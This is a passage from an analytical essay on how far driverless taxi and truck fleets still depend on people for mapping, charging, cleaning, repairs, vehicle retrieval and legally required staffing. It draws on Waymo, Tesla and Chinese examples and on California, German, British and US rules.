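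Carmakers quickly found substitutes for detailed maps. In March 2023, XPeng proposed a "commuting mode" in which owners train the car on their daily route instead of waiting for a detailed map (TMTPost, 2023). A person still has to drive the route first, but the owner does this unpaid. By April 2024, XPeng's city system worked in 260 cities, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG achieves 100% HD map-free intelligent driving in urban areas*.

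"Map-free" driving systems usually use a simpler map. *Autonomous Driving Map Industry Report* (2025) says that such systems are mainstream in China and that they find their position and route by matching the road layout they infer against a lightweight stored map. Accounts of Huawei's map use conflict, but Recode China AI's *Meet Tesla FSD's Fiercest Competitors in China* describes the company's 2025 system as still using high-definition maps alongside neural networks.

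Chinese firms that had planned to rely on detailed maps managed with much less when the maps proved too costly and slow to produce, much as California's tomato growers took up harvesting machines once they lost their cheap labour. The economics are different for a taxi company, which needs to map only the cities it serves. If a fleet the size of Waymo's in February 2026 served a city with as many roads as Shanghai and resurveyed them all every quarter at the higher rate, the surveys would cost about 2.5 cents per mile driven, excluding processing and checking. At that price, a taxi firm could sensibly keep using detailed maps even if it could manage without them.

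### With a driver watching, and without

All these Chinese systems have a driver to correct mistakes. If a system misreads the layout of a road once every 1,000 miles, an attentive driver can cope. A driverless fleet covering 4 million miles a week would make the same mistake 4,000 times, with nobody in the car to correct it. These systems show that supervised cars can do without high-definition maps, but driverless cars have to meet a much higher standard.

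Baidu, which runs driverless taxis in China, has argued that high-definition maps are essential if driverless cars are to succeed more than 99.99% of the time, according to 42HOW. But Baidu also sells maps, and it gave no comparison with cars that lacked them.

Tesla has long taken the opposite view. Elon Musk called high-definition maps impractical and too expensive, according to firsttruck's repost of the Nikkei article. Wayve, a London company, similarly claims that a single learned system can drive in cities where it has no such map. Tesla's driverless taxis could provide evidence that detailed maps are unnecessary, since they have no driver to correct the system when it misinterprets the road. But Tesla has published little about what stored map data the taxis use, and a company can prepare for a limited service area in ways that would be impractical for a whole country. To show that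 detailed maps are unnecessary, Tesla would have to disclose what map data the taxis use, along with their mileage and crash record.

Waymo entered this dispute in August 2026 with *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, which says that improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone is a "false summit". It argues that a system matures only when it is solely responsible for the driving, because driving without supervision reveals situations that "humans or simulations might unconsciously smooth over". Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* interpreted this as a rebuke to Tesla, though Waymo didn't name the company.

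Waymo also has a commercial motive. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) observed that the standards Waymo wants regulators and the industry to adopt favour a company with a long head start. Still, Waymo's argument against relying on supervised miles is sound, because a driver who steers slightly early to avoid a badly placed cone may never learn whether the software would have hit it. But the argument applies equally to a system that uses detailed maps, so it doesn't show that a car without them would fail once it drove alone.

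Waymo's own wording makes maps sound less than essential. The company calls its combination of cameras, lidar and radar "indispensable", but describes maps only as a "powerful 'prior'", meaning information the car has before it looks. It treats the map as one more input, which helps in poor visibility and on complicated roads, and lets Waymo carry passengers without a driver from the first trip in a new city. These are good reasons to keep a map, but they don't show that the cars need one to drive. Waymo's 200 million miles don't settle the question, because its cars had maps throughout. A direct test would be to remove the map, in simulation or in test cars, and count how many more mistakes the software made.

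### When the road changes first

A fleet that uses maps has to notice when they are wrong. In 2020 Waymo wrote that a car that finds a mismatch between its sensor data and its map can reroute itself and alert both the operations centre and the other cars. For lasting changes, such as a new crossing, the car uploads its data, and the correction goes to the whole fleet. Waymo had automated most of this process by then, but its mapping team still checked some changes. In 2026 it described its map-updating system as "AI-driven", though a recent Waymo job advert still describes a mapping team that builds and validates the maps.

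A large fleet passes the same places often. If 3,000 cars each drove 190 miles a day, spread evenly over a road network as long as Shanghai's, they would pass each point about 100 times a day. The map updates that Chinese carmakers found inadequate were quarterly. Real fleets are much less evenly spread, but even a quiet street might get a few visits a day.

Repeated visits also help with obstructed views. *OptiMVMap* (2026) combines camera images from several vehicles that passed within 60 metres of the same spot, preferably at least half an hour apart. A stop sign hidden from one car by a delivery van may be visible to another. *PredMapNet* (2026) uses a car's existing map history to guide its later predictions, and scored 77.3 on Argoverse 2. A fleet that kept and combined the maps its cars drew would have a stored map without anyone drawing it by hand.

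Automatic repair can spread a mistake to every car. If scaffolding hides a stop sign for a week and software deletes the sign from the fleet's map, more visits won't correct the error while the scaffolding is up. This is a good reason to have a person check important changes. A company could also require stronger evidence for deleting a sign than for adding one, or have its cars keep stopping there until they have a clear view of the spot. Some of the checking is already moving into software. Waymo's advert for a *Product Manager, Mapping (Data Quality & Tooling)* lists running simulations to find faults in maps and confirm that they are ready for use.

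However quickly maps are updated, some car will be the first to reach a road that has just changed. Waymo says its cars can recognise a closure or construction zone that is missing from the map and adjust as they drive. If so, they can drive at least short distances where the map is wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an accurate map is essential everywhere. When a car can't interpret the change, it requests remote advice, as in Waymo's example of the oddly placed cones. The remaining difficulty is again understanding rare, unusual scenes, and better maps would not remove it.

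A change in the law is harder for a fleet to detect than a change in the road. If San Francisco lowered the speed limit for passing buses in safety zones without putting up signs, the cars' sensors would not detect it. Waymo consults local officials and traffic engineers about such rules. Software could monitor published regulations and propose changes to the map, but a company would still want a person to check the software's interpretation, because a misread rule could cause all of the company's cars in the city to break the law.

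The evidence favours the view that dependence on people for mapping is a design choice. Waymo's cars already detect road changes and share them, and existing methods can produce much of a map from the cars' recordings. The remaining human work is mostly surveying new cities, which a fleet doesn't need in order to keep running where it already operates, and checking map corrections. A mistaken correction is more likely to cause a detour, a traffic violation or sometimes a crash than to stop the whole fleet. The main doubt is whether automatic corrections would stay accurate for years with nobody checking them, especially after a storm or earthquake had changed hundreds of streets at once.

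## Can charging, cleaning, repair and rescue be done without people?

Charging a car takes a person or a machine, whereas software alone can correct a map. The table lists the main physical jobs in a fleet like Waymo's, roughly in order of how often each car needs them. The tyre figure assumes that a set lasts 35,000 miles, or about six months at 190 miles a day.

| Job | How often per car | Who does it now | A machine that does it, or part of it |
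|---|---|---|---|
| Charging | About once a day | Depot staff | Battery-swapping stations, a commercial product in China |
| Cleaning the cabin | As needed, often after weekend nights | Depot cleaners | A robot arm, which Tesla demonstrated in 2024 |
| Cleaning sensors | As needed, often during charging | The car itself, then depot staff | Built-in wipers and sprays, already in use |
| Changing tyres | About twice a year | Technicians | Wheel-changing robots, which American tyre shops have piloted |
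| Other repairs | Varies | Technicians | Software that identifies known faults, already in use |
| Retrieving a stopped car | Not public | Roadside crews, towing firms, sometimes police | Robots that lift and park cars, a product for car parks |

Waymo expects to keep employing people for this work. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said in March 2026 that the company would still need technicians and operators (Burleigh, 2026). She was responding to fears that driverless cars destroy jobs, so her remark is better evidence of Waymo's hiring plans than of what machines could do.

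### Inside a depot

The contract worker whom Reist interviewed in July 2026 looked after part of a San Francisco parking lot where Waymo's cars charge. According to Guillaud (2026), in *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis*, the worker checked the cars while they charged, cleaned their sensors, copied their data to external storage and made sure they had received software updates. A work phone listed each car's problems, and a set procedure covered most of them. The main technical fix was to switch the car off and back on half an hour later, and the fix for one listed fault was to move the car forward a few centimetres.

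Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* (2026) reports that the job paid $29 an hour and came with one week of training. The worker was employed by Transdev US, a contractor that sends people to different depots and tells them where to go two hours before a shift. The A.V. Club's *Read This* quotes the worker as saying, "We're hired for our capacity to do labor and not for our labor itself."

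Software already guides much of this job. The phone shows the worker what the fault is, and the worker follows a set procedure to fix it by hand. The routine work is therefore a good candidate for automation, especially because it follows known steps on identical cars in a building the company controls. But a task that a person can learn in a week can still be hard for a robot, especially if it involves reaching into awkward places.

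Some depot work exists only because the cars drive badly in tight spaces. Cars entering and leaving a depot block one another, and because they don't communicate, each waits for the others to clear its path. The worker described jams of fifty cars, with passers-by shouting at the staff. Waymo and Transdev discourage staff from stepping in, on the grounds that the cars would never learn to sort out the jams themselves. Staff who do step in must board each car, disengage it and record a reason. A central system that assigned every car a path and a turn, as warehouses already do with fleets of robots, could prevent most of these jams.

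Depots appear to use much more labour than remote advice does. Jalopnik reports about 70 workers per depot and a fleet of more than 3,800 vehicles, but it doesn't give the number of depots, so the number of workers per car is uncertain. Herger's October pictures showed about 200 cars parked in one San Francisco depot in mid-afternoon, when many others would have been on the road. If a depot serves between 200 and 400 cars, it has about one worker for every three to six cars.

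At 40 hours a week each, those 70 workers would spend three to six minutes per passenger trip, at a wage cost of about $1.50 to $3. Remote advice takes under two minutes and costs about 59 cents. With 300 cars per depot, wages would come to about $14,000 per car per year, or $280 million for a fleet of 20,000. A firm with that many cars would have a strong reason to automate whatever it could, so low wages explain the use of people in depots less well than the use of people for remote advice.

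### Charging

Bonos reports in *When robot taxis get stuck, a secret army of humans* that Waymo's cars drive themselves to charging lots, where people plug them in. Plugging in the cars is the most urgent physical job in the fleet, but it is also among the easiest to automate, and engineers have at least three ways to do so.

One way to recharge a car without a person plugging it in is to swap its battery. The Chinese carmaker Nio has built thousands of stations where a car parks over a machine that unbolts the empty battery from below and fits a charged one in a few minutes. Drivers use them every day, so the product is mature. But it works only with cars designed for it, and the operator has to own spare batteries.

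A robot arm could also plug in the cable. Tesla showed a prototype in 2015 that found the charging socket and connected itself. A depot suits such an arm because the cars are all alike, can park in almost exactly the same spot each time, and can open their own charging flaps if the maker fits a motor.

Wireless charging needs no robotic arm. A coil in the floor creates a changing magnetic field, which produces a current in a second coil under the car. This wastes a little more energy than a cable, and the car has to stop in the right place, which a driverless car can do well. Tesla said in 2024 that its Cybercab, a two-seat driverless taxi, would charge this way.

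Waymo has not explained how its newest vehicle, a van called the Ojai, charges in its depots. Waymo's *Same Driver, new vehicle* (2026) mentions only "streamlined charging solutions", which could range from a better-placed socket to a wireless pad. If a person still plugs it in, the reason is probably cost. If plugging in takes two minutes a day, the labor costs about $350 per car per year, and automating it would save even less at a depot that still needs people for other work.

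Charging therefore fits the view that dependence on people is a design choice better than any other physical job. It is the most urgent job people do for an electric fleet, and machines already do it commercially elsewhere.

### Cleaning up after passengers

Automatic car washes have cleaned the outsides of cars for decades, and the main complication for a driverless car is the sensors that stick out of its body. Cabins are harder to clean automatically. Jalopnik's account of the interview describes constant vomit and feces, especially on weekend nights, and two pigs' heads rolling around on a back seat. The worker guessed that a passenger had bought the heads and forgotten them.

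A camera can find a mess much more easily than a machine can remove it. Waymo's passenger safety plan, in its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), says that Waymo may use cabin cameras to check that cars are clean and to find lost items. The depot worker thought that nobody really reviewed the footage. Both could be true if Waymo looks at the footage only when it has a reason to. Even if nobody reviews it, software could compare the cabin before and after each ride.

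When Tesla presented the Cybercab in 2024, it showed a video of a robot arm vacuuming a cabin and wiping a screen under conditions Tesla had chosen. A machine that worked unattended would have to get vomit out of a seat-belt buckle and tell a lost earring from a piece of litter. Smooth floors, sealed seats and removable covers could make this easier. A fleet could also keep a few spare cars to replace any that the machine failed to clean.

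Passengers create other work. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man in Los Angeles who was riding home late at night when firefighters opened the door and asked if he was all right. *Waymo Riders Are Falling Asleep, Finding Trash, Giving Birth* (Kalmowitz, 2026) also reports a birth. These problems come from carrying passengers rather than from removing the driver, so freight fleets don't have them.

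A taxi firm has to clean its cabins to keep its customers, but cars with dirty cabins can still drive. A fleet of them could carry parcels, which would be enough for adequacy in Cotra's sense. Only the sensors have to be clean for the vehicles to keep driving.

### Sensors, tyres and unfamiliar faults

Waymo's cars clean their sensors with small wipers and sprays as they drive. Depot staff remove any dirt that remains, and can use their phones to stop a spinning lidar to inspect and wipe it. A fixed machine that washed each sensor at the charging bay would be a simple extension of the car wash.

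Software already does some of the calibration. If two cameras and a lidar all detect the same lamp post, software can compare its apparent positions and correct for a sensor that has shifted slightly. Software cannot tighten a loose bracket or replace a cracked lens, so a technician does that now. A robot could do it more easily if the maker designed each sensor to click in and out as a single unit.

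Changing tyres is also a regular, predictable job. In the early 2020s, a start-up called RoboTire piloted robots in American tyre shops that removed and refitted car wheels. Such a robot would suit a fleet of identical cars much better than a shop where customers bring many different models. At two sets of tyres per car per year, 3,800 cars would need about 21 sets a day. That is enough work to justify a few machines, but it is spread over more than a dozen cities.

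Repairs are harder to automate when nobody has seen the fault before, because there is no procedure to follow until someone has worked out what is wrong. The worker in Reist's interview could only follow set procedures, and cars with problems went to mechanics at a separate workshop. Suppose a camera cuts out only after an hour of driving on a hot day. The cause might be the camera, its cable, a connector or the computer. A mechanic might warm the parts one by one, then wiggle the connector and feel that it is loose.

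Part of this work is reasoning, and AI systems may soon do that part well. Cotra and Lee discuss a world in which AI directs the physical work of people wearing cameras and earpieces. The depot worker's phone is a crude early version of this arrangement. Lee expects AI to be able to direct people this way a decade or more before robots can do everything people can at a reasonable cost.

Lee also warns that much practical knowledge exists only in people's heads. He thinks that if all the semiconductor industry's workers vanished but its machines and textbooks survived, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a capable enough system could rediscover the rest by experiment. Her reply is stronger for taxis than for chips, because a car is much simpler than a chip factory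 and a fleet operator can record every repair its mechanics make.

An owner without mechanics could also skip diagnosis and replace every part that might be at fault, then scrap the car if that failed. This would be wasteful, but it would turn an open-ended problem into a series of known steps. It would work only as long as someone else kept making the parts and the cars.

Some faults need no physical work. Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars in June 2026 after at least 13 cases of cars driving into motorway construction zones, and it attributed the problem to software, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). The cars kept running on surface streets.

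### The open door

Car doors are the clearest example of a hardware change removing human work. When a passenger leaves a door open, a taxi driver can ask them to close it or get out and do it, but a Waymo Jaguar is stuck. Philip Koopman told Bonos that drivers have two jobs: "Don't hit stuff and be the captain of the ship." Closing doors is part of the captain's job, which software that only drives can't do.

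Waymo's first remedy for a door that wasn't fully shut was to ask whoever was nearby to close it. Bonos describes a man on the Sunset Strip in Los Angeles who heard a request from a stopped car for someone to close its right rear door. The door looked closed to him, and he helped only after a driver stuck behind the car began honking. He pushed the door fully shut and the car drove off.

When no one helps close a door left open, Waymo pays someone to do it, such as Honk drivers in Los Angeles, who get up to $24. In Atlanta, Waymo ran a pilot with the delivery company DoorDash, which alerted nearby couriers. The Independent's *Waymo is paying DoorDash drivers to close robotaxi doors left open* describes an offer of $6.25, plus $5 once the courier sent proof. The companies called an open door a "rare event" in a statement to 404 Media for its article *Waymo Is Getting DoorDashers to Close Doors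 on Self Driving Cars*. The courier's $11.25 is about half the top Honk rate, probably because a courier on foot or in a car costs less to send than a tow truck.

Keith Chen, an economist who once worked for Uber, suggested to Bonos that Waymo could offer riders a discount for closing the doors of nearby cars. That would be even cheaper, but a person would still do the work. The Ojai removes that work because its sliding doors can open and close automatically, as Bonos reported when Waymo was still testing the vehicle. In February 2026, Waymo and DoorDash said that future Waymo vehicles would have automated doors, according to Euronews (2026).

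The new vehicle, the Ojai, entered service quickly. California's Public Utilities Commission approved it for driverless passenger service on 14 August (CPUC, 2026, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*). Five days later, Waymo opened it to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). By 21 August, about half the vehicles at one San Francisco depot seemed to be Ojais (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Depot in San Francisco on August 21st, 2026*). The Jaguars will still need people to shut their doors until Waymo retires them.

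Even with powered doors, someone will occasionally have to be sent to a car. Cesar Marenco, who owns a towing company in Inglewood, once freed a Waymo by removing a seat belt that had caught in its rear door. A motor can reopen the door and try again, but it can't remove the belt, so the car would have to ask a passer-by to move it or wait for a worker.

For years, people had to shut Waymo's doors because Waymo had put its software into a car designed for a driver, not because driverless taxis need people at the kerb. The problem was fixable because the fault is the same every time. A door in a known place is open, and one motor can close it. Unfamiliar faults, and many of the situations that leave a car stranded, don't have these features.

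### Fetching stopped cars

No public data show how often a person has to retrieve a driverless car in California. Waymo treats the reports on stopped cars that it sends to the state as confidential. Platform Aeronaut's *Reported vehicle IDs* notes that the public versions of the state filings may omit whole tables of numbers while regulators review confidentiality claims.

The best count of retrievals comes from San Francisco's power cut of December 2025, when there were at least 63. Waymo's filing on the outage says the company knew of two cases in which first responders disengaged a car and moved it themselves. The day was exceptional, so the count cannot be used to estimate the normal rate.

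Collision rates are another partial clue to how often cars need to be retrieved. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* puts Waymo's rate in California at 7.1 collisions per 100,000 trips in the last quarter of 2025, or about one every 14,000 trips. At that rate, a fleet of 3,800 cars would have about five collisions a day. The number of retrievals could be higher or lower, because many cars can still drive after a collision and others get stranded without hitting anything.

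Under Waymo's safety plan, a Roadside Assistance team retrieves vehicles, and the company may also use outside towing firms. While a car waits, staff can play a message from its speakers: "I can't move at the moment but help is on the way." If the car had a passenger, an agent can send another driverless Waymo to finish the trip, which is usually enough to rescue the passenger.

Many retrievals require someone to climb in and drive the car away only because nobody can move it remotely. The car's wheels, motor and brakes work, but its software won't proceed. Tesla's remote operators can already do some of this driving at low speed. But the depot worker recalled a fire at which police could not move a Waymo and remote staff struggled to connect to it. The worker also said that the button that disengages the driving system does nothing until a software command unlocks it.

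A car with a flat battery is harder, because something has to bring power to it or carry it away. Waymo told Bonos that its cars rarely run out of charge outside a depot, though two towing operators in Los Angeles said they had collected such cars. Better planning could prevent most of these cases. For the rest, a driverless truck could carry a charger or a lifting machine. In 2019, the French company Stanley Robotics began using robots at Lyon airport to lift parked cars by their wheels and carry them to a space. These robots work on smooth ground, away from traffic, with undamaged cars, so a street version would need much more engineering but probably no new science.

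Rescuers face a different scene after each serious crash. A wheel may have folded under the car, glass and fluid may cover the road, and the battery may be about to catch fire. Someone has to decide what is safe to touch, find a part strong enough to pull on, and clear the debris while traffic passes. Changing one part of the car cannot eliminate this work, and a robot that made a mistake could start a fire or injure someone.

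The speed of rescue matters too. San Diego's transit agency objected to Waymo's expansion partly because stopped cars might block its buses and trolley tracks. State officials ruled the objection outside the scope of their review, but the worry is reasonable. A machine that took six hours to rescue a car would be good enough at the kerb, but far too slow if the car were blocking the tracks.

Hiring outside rescuers is cheap when a fleet needs only a few, but they may be unavailable when it needs dozens at once. During the power cut, one San Francisco towing company refused Waymo's requests because Waymo offered less than the $250 the company normally charges to send a flatbed truck for an all-wheel-drive car. Its manager also worried about having to pay for damage to the sensors.

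### Trucks

A driverless truck is more complicated to look after than a taxi. Before each trip, someone checks the tyres, brakes, lights and coupling. Sensors can monitor tyre pressure and brake wear, and the Israeli company UVeye sells camera arches that check a vehicle's tyres, underside and bodywork as it drives through. This equipment can detect faults, but people still have to fix them. Interiano described the apprenticeship that Aurora supports as preparation for careers in the field, which suggests that the company expects to need these workers for some time.

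Fuelling is easier to automate. A diesel truck can run for more than a thousand miles on full tanks, so it can always refuel at its own depot, and companies have already tested robot arms at ordinary fuel pumps. Connecting a trailer is harder to automate because someone has to join the air hoses and electrical cable between it and the tractor. Automatic couplings exist, but they require matching equipment on every trailer, and many trailers belong to customers.

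Recovering an overturned truck is probably the hardest physical job in running a driverless fleet. A loaded American truck can weigh 36 tonnes. A recovery crew may have to unload it, contain leaking fuel, decide where the damaged frame can bear a strap, and lift it with two or more cranes without tearing it apart. Such crashes are rare, so a robot would get little practice at this work and its builder would earn little from it.

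A fleet could survive the loss of one truck, but the wreck might block the only good road between two depots and stop every truck behind it. Simple estimates of how long an abandoned fleet would last assume that each stranded vehicle harms only itself. That assumption is wrong when roads are blocked or depots are jammed, so rescue may be more important than one would expect from the number of strandings.

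### How reliable would the robots have to be?

A robot that works 95% of the time may be useless for one of these jobs and more than adequate for another, depending on how often the job comes up. Suppose a car drops out of the fleet for good whenever a robot fails at a job. Failing at one charge in twenty would remove half the fleet in two weeks, while failing at one tyre change in twenty would take almost seven years to do the same.

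The next table shows how reliable the machines would have to be at each job, taken separately, for half the fleet to still be running after five years. The figure for strandings uses the earlier illustrative rate of one per 10,000 miles.

| Job | Times per car in five years | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Charging | 1,825 | 99.96% |
| Retrieving a stranded car | 35 | 98% |
| Changing a set of tyres | 10 | 93% |

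These rates apply after all attempts, so a single attempt can be much less reliable. A charging arm that succeeded only 90% of the time would reach 99.99% if a car could try four chargers and each failure were independent. But a bent socket on the car would make all four attempts fail, so such faults would have to affect fewer than one charge in about 2,600 unless something could repair the socket.

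Charging therefore needs the highest reliability, but it is also the job for which engineers can build a specialised machine, test it millions of times and let it retry when it fails. Rescue and repair can tolerate more failures, but the jobs vary far more. A robot that succeeded at 98% of the tasks in a laboratory test might do much worse at the roadside, because the test would include only tasks that its designers had thought of. To show that robots could keep a fleet running, someone would have to send them to every fault and stranding over many months and count the vehicles they failed to return to service.

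Specialised machines are unlikely to cover all of these situations, so doing without people depends largely on general-purpose robots. Cotra says companies are already making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but concedes that the robots are not yet very useful. She attributes this mainly to their software, while Lee gives more emphasis to the limitations of their hands.

Clara Collier, who interviewed them, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that robots lack even the touch sensors needed to collect the right training data. She also raised the possibility that robots may not need to copy human touch. Driverless cars, for example, use lidar and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes. A robot mechanic could likewise use a camera in its wrist or a torque sensor in its wrench. Fleet owners can also make the job easier by fitting large connectors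 and parts that come out in one piece, much as Waymo dealt with open doors by changing the van.

The robots would need maintenance too. Lee gives the cautionary example of Starship, whose small robots deliver lunches along pavements at four miles an hour. He saw them working well six years before the interview and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but they still aren't. Lee doesn't think the hardware needed any major breakthrough. He suspects the delay came partly from the work of making the robots more reliable and easier to repair, and partly from the cost of the people who maintain them.

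## How much human support is there because the law requires it?

Some of the people who support a driverless fleet might keep their jobs even if machines could do the work well and cheaply, because a law requires a person or the company fears being sued without one. Neither low wages nor the limits of machines would explain these jobs, so they don't fit the view that human support is a design choice or the view that it is a deep constraint. The number of such jobs depends on which tasks each law requires a person to do.

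### California's rules on remote staff

California first allowed driverless testing and commercial service on 2 April 2018, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The California DMV wrote the original rules assuming that someone would monitor the vehicles. Its *Order to Adopt* defined a remote operator as a person who "engages and monitors" the vehicle. Manufacturers had to certify that each driverless vehicle had a communication link to such a person, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018).

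The rules that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026 require less human support. Under *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a vehicle must have a link through which it can seek and receive remote support "as applicable". The company must monitor the vehicle and the link continuously, but software can do that. It must also have a process for keeping its maps current, though the rules don't require people to do this work.

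California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets staffing standards that also apply to commercial fleets. Remote assistants need a driving licence and training for each type of request they answer, and remote drivers also need a nearly clean driving record. A company that uses assistants chooses how many to have on duty, but must explain how it decides. These provisions do not require a company to provide remote advice.

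California does, however, require a person to be available to talk to emergency crews. Since 1 July 2026, a 2024 statute, AB 1777, has required companies to staff a telephone line whenever their vehicles are on public roads. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces the wording, which requires "a remote human operator" to answer within 30 seconds, know the situation of the company's vehicles, and be able to immobilise a vehicle or have it move as an official directs. Taxis also need a voice link that lets an officer beside the car reach such a person just as quickly.

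The same statute deals with a similar problem without requiring a person. An emergency official can send a message marking off an area, and the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. Software could receive the message and redirect the cars by itself.

### What changes in 2028

California's governor signed SB 1246 on 30 September 2026, and all its provisions, including the penalties, take effect on 1 July 2028. Before the bill passed, Conklin (2026) pointed out in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that companies had no legal duty to help at the scene when their vehicles crashed or blocked a road. From July 2028, a company must immediately send a "local incident technician" when a vehicle is stuck or blocking traffic, or when an emergency official requests one. The technician must be able to move or tow the vehicle. The company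 must also have enough remote staff to respond immediately to every request for their support, unless the phone network fails.

A court may fine a company up to $5,000 for each breach of the dispatch rules and up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician. These fines are small compared with wages. At the $29 an hour that one San Francisco depot job paid, keeping one technician on duty around the clock costs about $254,000 a year, as much as 25 of the larger fines. Companies probably have more to fear from the DMV's power to limit a fleet's size or where it drives, which is described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

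Earlier drafts of the law would have created far more jobs. One required a remote worker for every three taxis. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) describes amendments in May that changed this to one for every five and set a target of 20 minutes for technicians to arrive. The final law contains neither the ratio nor the target. With 1,200 taxis on the road in San Francisco, the first ratio would have required 400 remote workers on duty and the second 240. At Waymo's ratio in February 2026, the same number of taxis would have had 28.

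The drafts would also have required all remote staff to be in the United States and hold California licences, according to Senator Cortese's office. The final law keeps the location rule only for remote drivers, who must also hold a licence valid in California. Waymo can therefore keep its advisers in the Philippines, even though the law's preamble states that anyone who gives a vehicle remote input should be in the country.

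Some support for the bill had little to do with engineering. The bill was sponsored by the union SEIU California, and its preamble mentions the displacement of transport workers, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). The libertarian Reason Foundation argued in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* that the bill would impose rigid mandates just as the DMV was finishing a careful update of its own rules. The union's interest in jobs is a reason not to treat the staffing rule as evidence of what the vehicles need, though it doesn't make the rule unnecessary.

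### Germany and Britain

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. Each vehicle must have a "technical supervisor", whom the Act defines as a natural person able to deactivate the vehicle and approve its manoeuvres remotely. If a car can pass a broken-down lorry only by crossing a solid line, for example, it must stop, enter a minimal risk condition and propose a way round, which the supervisor then decides whether to approve. Supervisors don't have to watch continuously, and the Act doesn't limit how many vehicles one person may supervise.

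In Germany, the dependence on a person can be purely legal, because the car has to wait for approval even if its software has already found the right manoeuvre. A 2022 ordinance also required supervisors to have an engineering or technician's qualification. Waymo's agents do similar work with a driving licence and company training, which suggests that the qualification isn't strictly necessary for giving advice, though German supervisors must also assess technical faults.

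Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes almost the opposite approach. A vehicle counts as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings so as to intervene immediately in the driving. A service with nobody in charge on board needs a licensed operator, which can be a company, to detect and respond to problems during journeys. The Act leaves staffing to later regulations, and the government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. Depending on those regulations, an operator might be able to use software for much of the detection and response.

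### American proposals

Representative Kevin Mullin introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act in July 2026. It would require emergency plans, a 24-hour hotline and digital exclusion zones, much as California already does, according to *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (Maxwell, 2026). The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Senator Markey's office (2026) announced in March that he would soon introduce a bill on where remote assistants work, what qualifications they need and how much signal delay is acceptable.

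A proposal in Washington, DC, could have a larger effect on staffing. Rogers (2026) reports in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* that the revised bill of November 2026 would let the city's regulator set a ratio of remote operators to vehicles, limit operators' hours and require them to have driving licences. The bill would also give rideshare drivers the right to bargain collectively.

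Federal regulators are working on requirements for how the vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). A company could meet requirements of that kind with either people or software.

### Rules written with a driver in mind

Many older vehicle rules require a person only because regulators assumed every vehicle would have a driver. On 30 July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration cleared Zoox to charge for rides in vehicles without steering wheels, subject to state and local approval, as ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reported. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 of them over two years. The agency had also proposed letting robotaxis operate without brake pedals, but had not yet finalized that rule.

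A car without a steering wheel is harder for a police officer to move. SB 1246 therefore requires that remote staff be able to switch such a car off, have it move as an official directs, or put it in neutral so that the official can push it. In this case, dropping a rule that assumed a driver gave legislators a reason to require remote support.

Trucking companies have fought over the rule on warning triangles. When a truck stops at the roadside, federal rules require its driver to set out three warning devices within ten minutes. On a divided highway, they go about 10, 100 and 200 feet behind the truck. A driverless truck can turn on its hazard lights, but it has nobody aboard to set out the triangles.

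In January 2023 Waymo, which was then also developing trucks, and Aurora asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration for permission to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. The agency refused in December 2024 because it was not satisfied that the beacons would be as safe. Aurora sued the following month. In October 2025 the agency granted a renewable three-month waiver that allowed the beacons.

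Without a waiver, the rule could require a large staff. A crew driving at 60 miles an hour can go 10 miles in either direction in ten minutes, so each crew could serve at most 20 miles of road. A 240-mile route such as Dallas to Houston would need 12 crews on duty, or about 50 full-time employees if each crew were one person and the trucks ran day and night. Experiments can test whether beacons warn other drivers as well as triangles do. If they do, there would be no technical need for those employees.

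### Fear of being sued

A company may also keep people because a court might think it careless not to. The best-known American test of carelessness comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that leaving out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and *L* is the size of the loss. He concluded that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

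At $20 an hour, Waymo's remote advice cost about 59 cents a trip in February 2026. Under Hand's test, dropping the advisers would be negligent if it added more than 59 cents of expected harm per trip. One extra $1 million injury in every 1.7 million trips, or about one a month at Waymo's pace then, would be enough. A cautious lawyer would probably advise keeping the advisers unless the company had strong evidence that its cars were just as safe without them.

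Whether fear of lawsuits gives companies a reason to keep human agents depends partly on the technology. If software could do the agents' job equally well, removing them would add no harm, and companies would have no reason under Hand's test to keep them. But a company might still keep them for years while it gathered evidence that would persuade a jury. Human advice can also create liability. If the car that passed the Austin school bus because of an agent's wrong answer had hit a child, that answer might have made the company liable. Companies seldom say they hire people for fear of lawsuits, so it is hard to measure how many they employ for that reason.

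### Which came first, the staff or the rule

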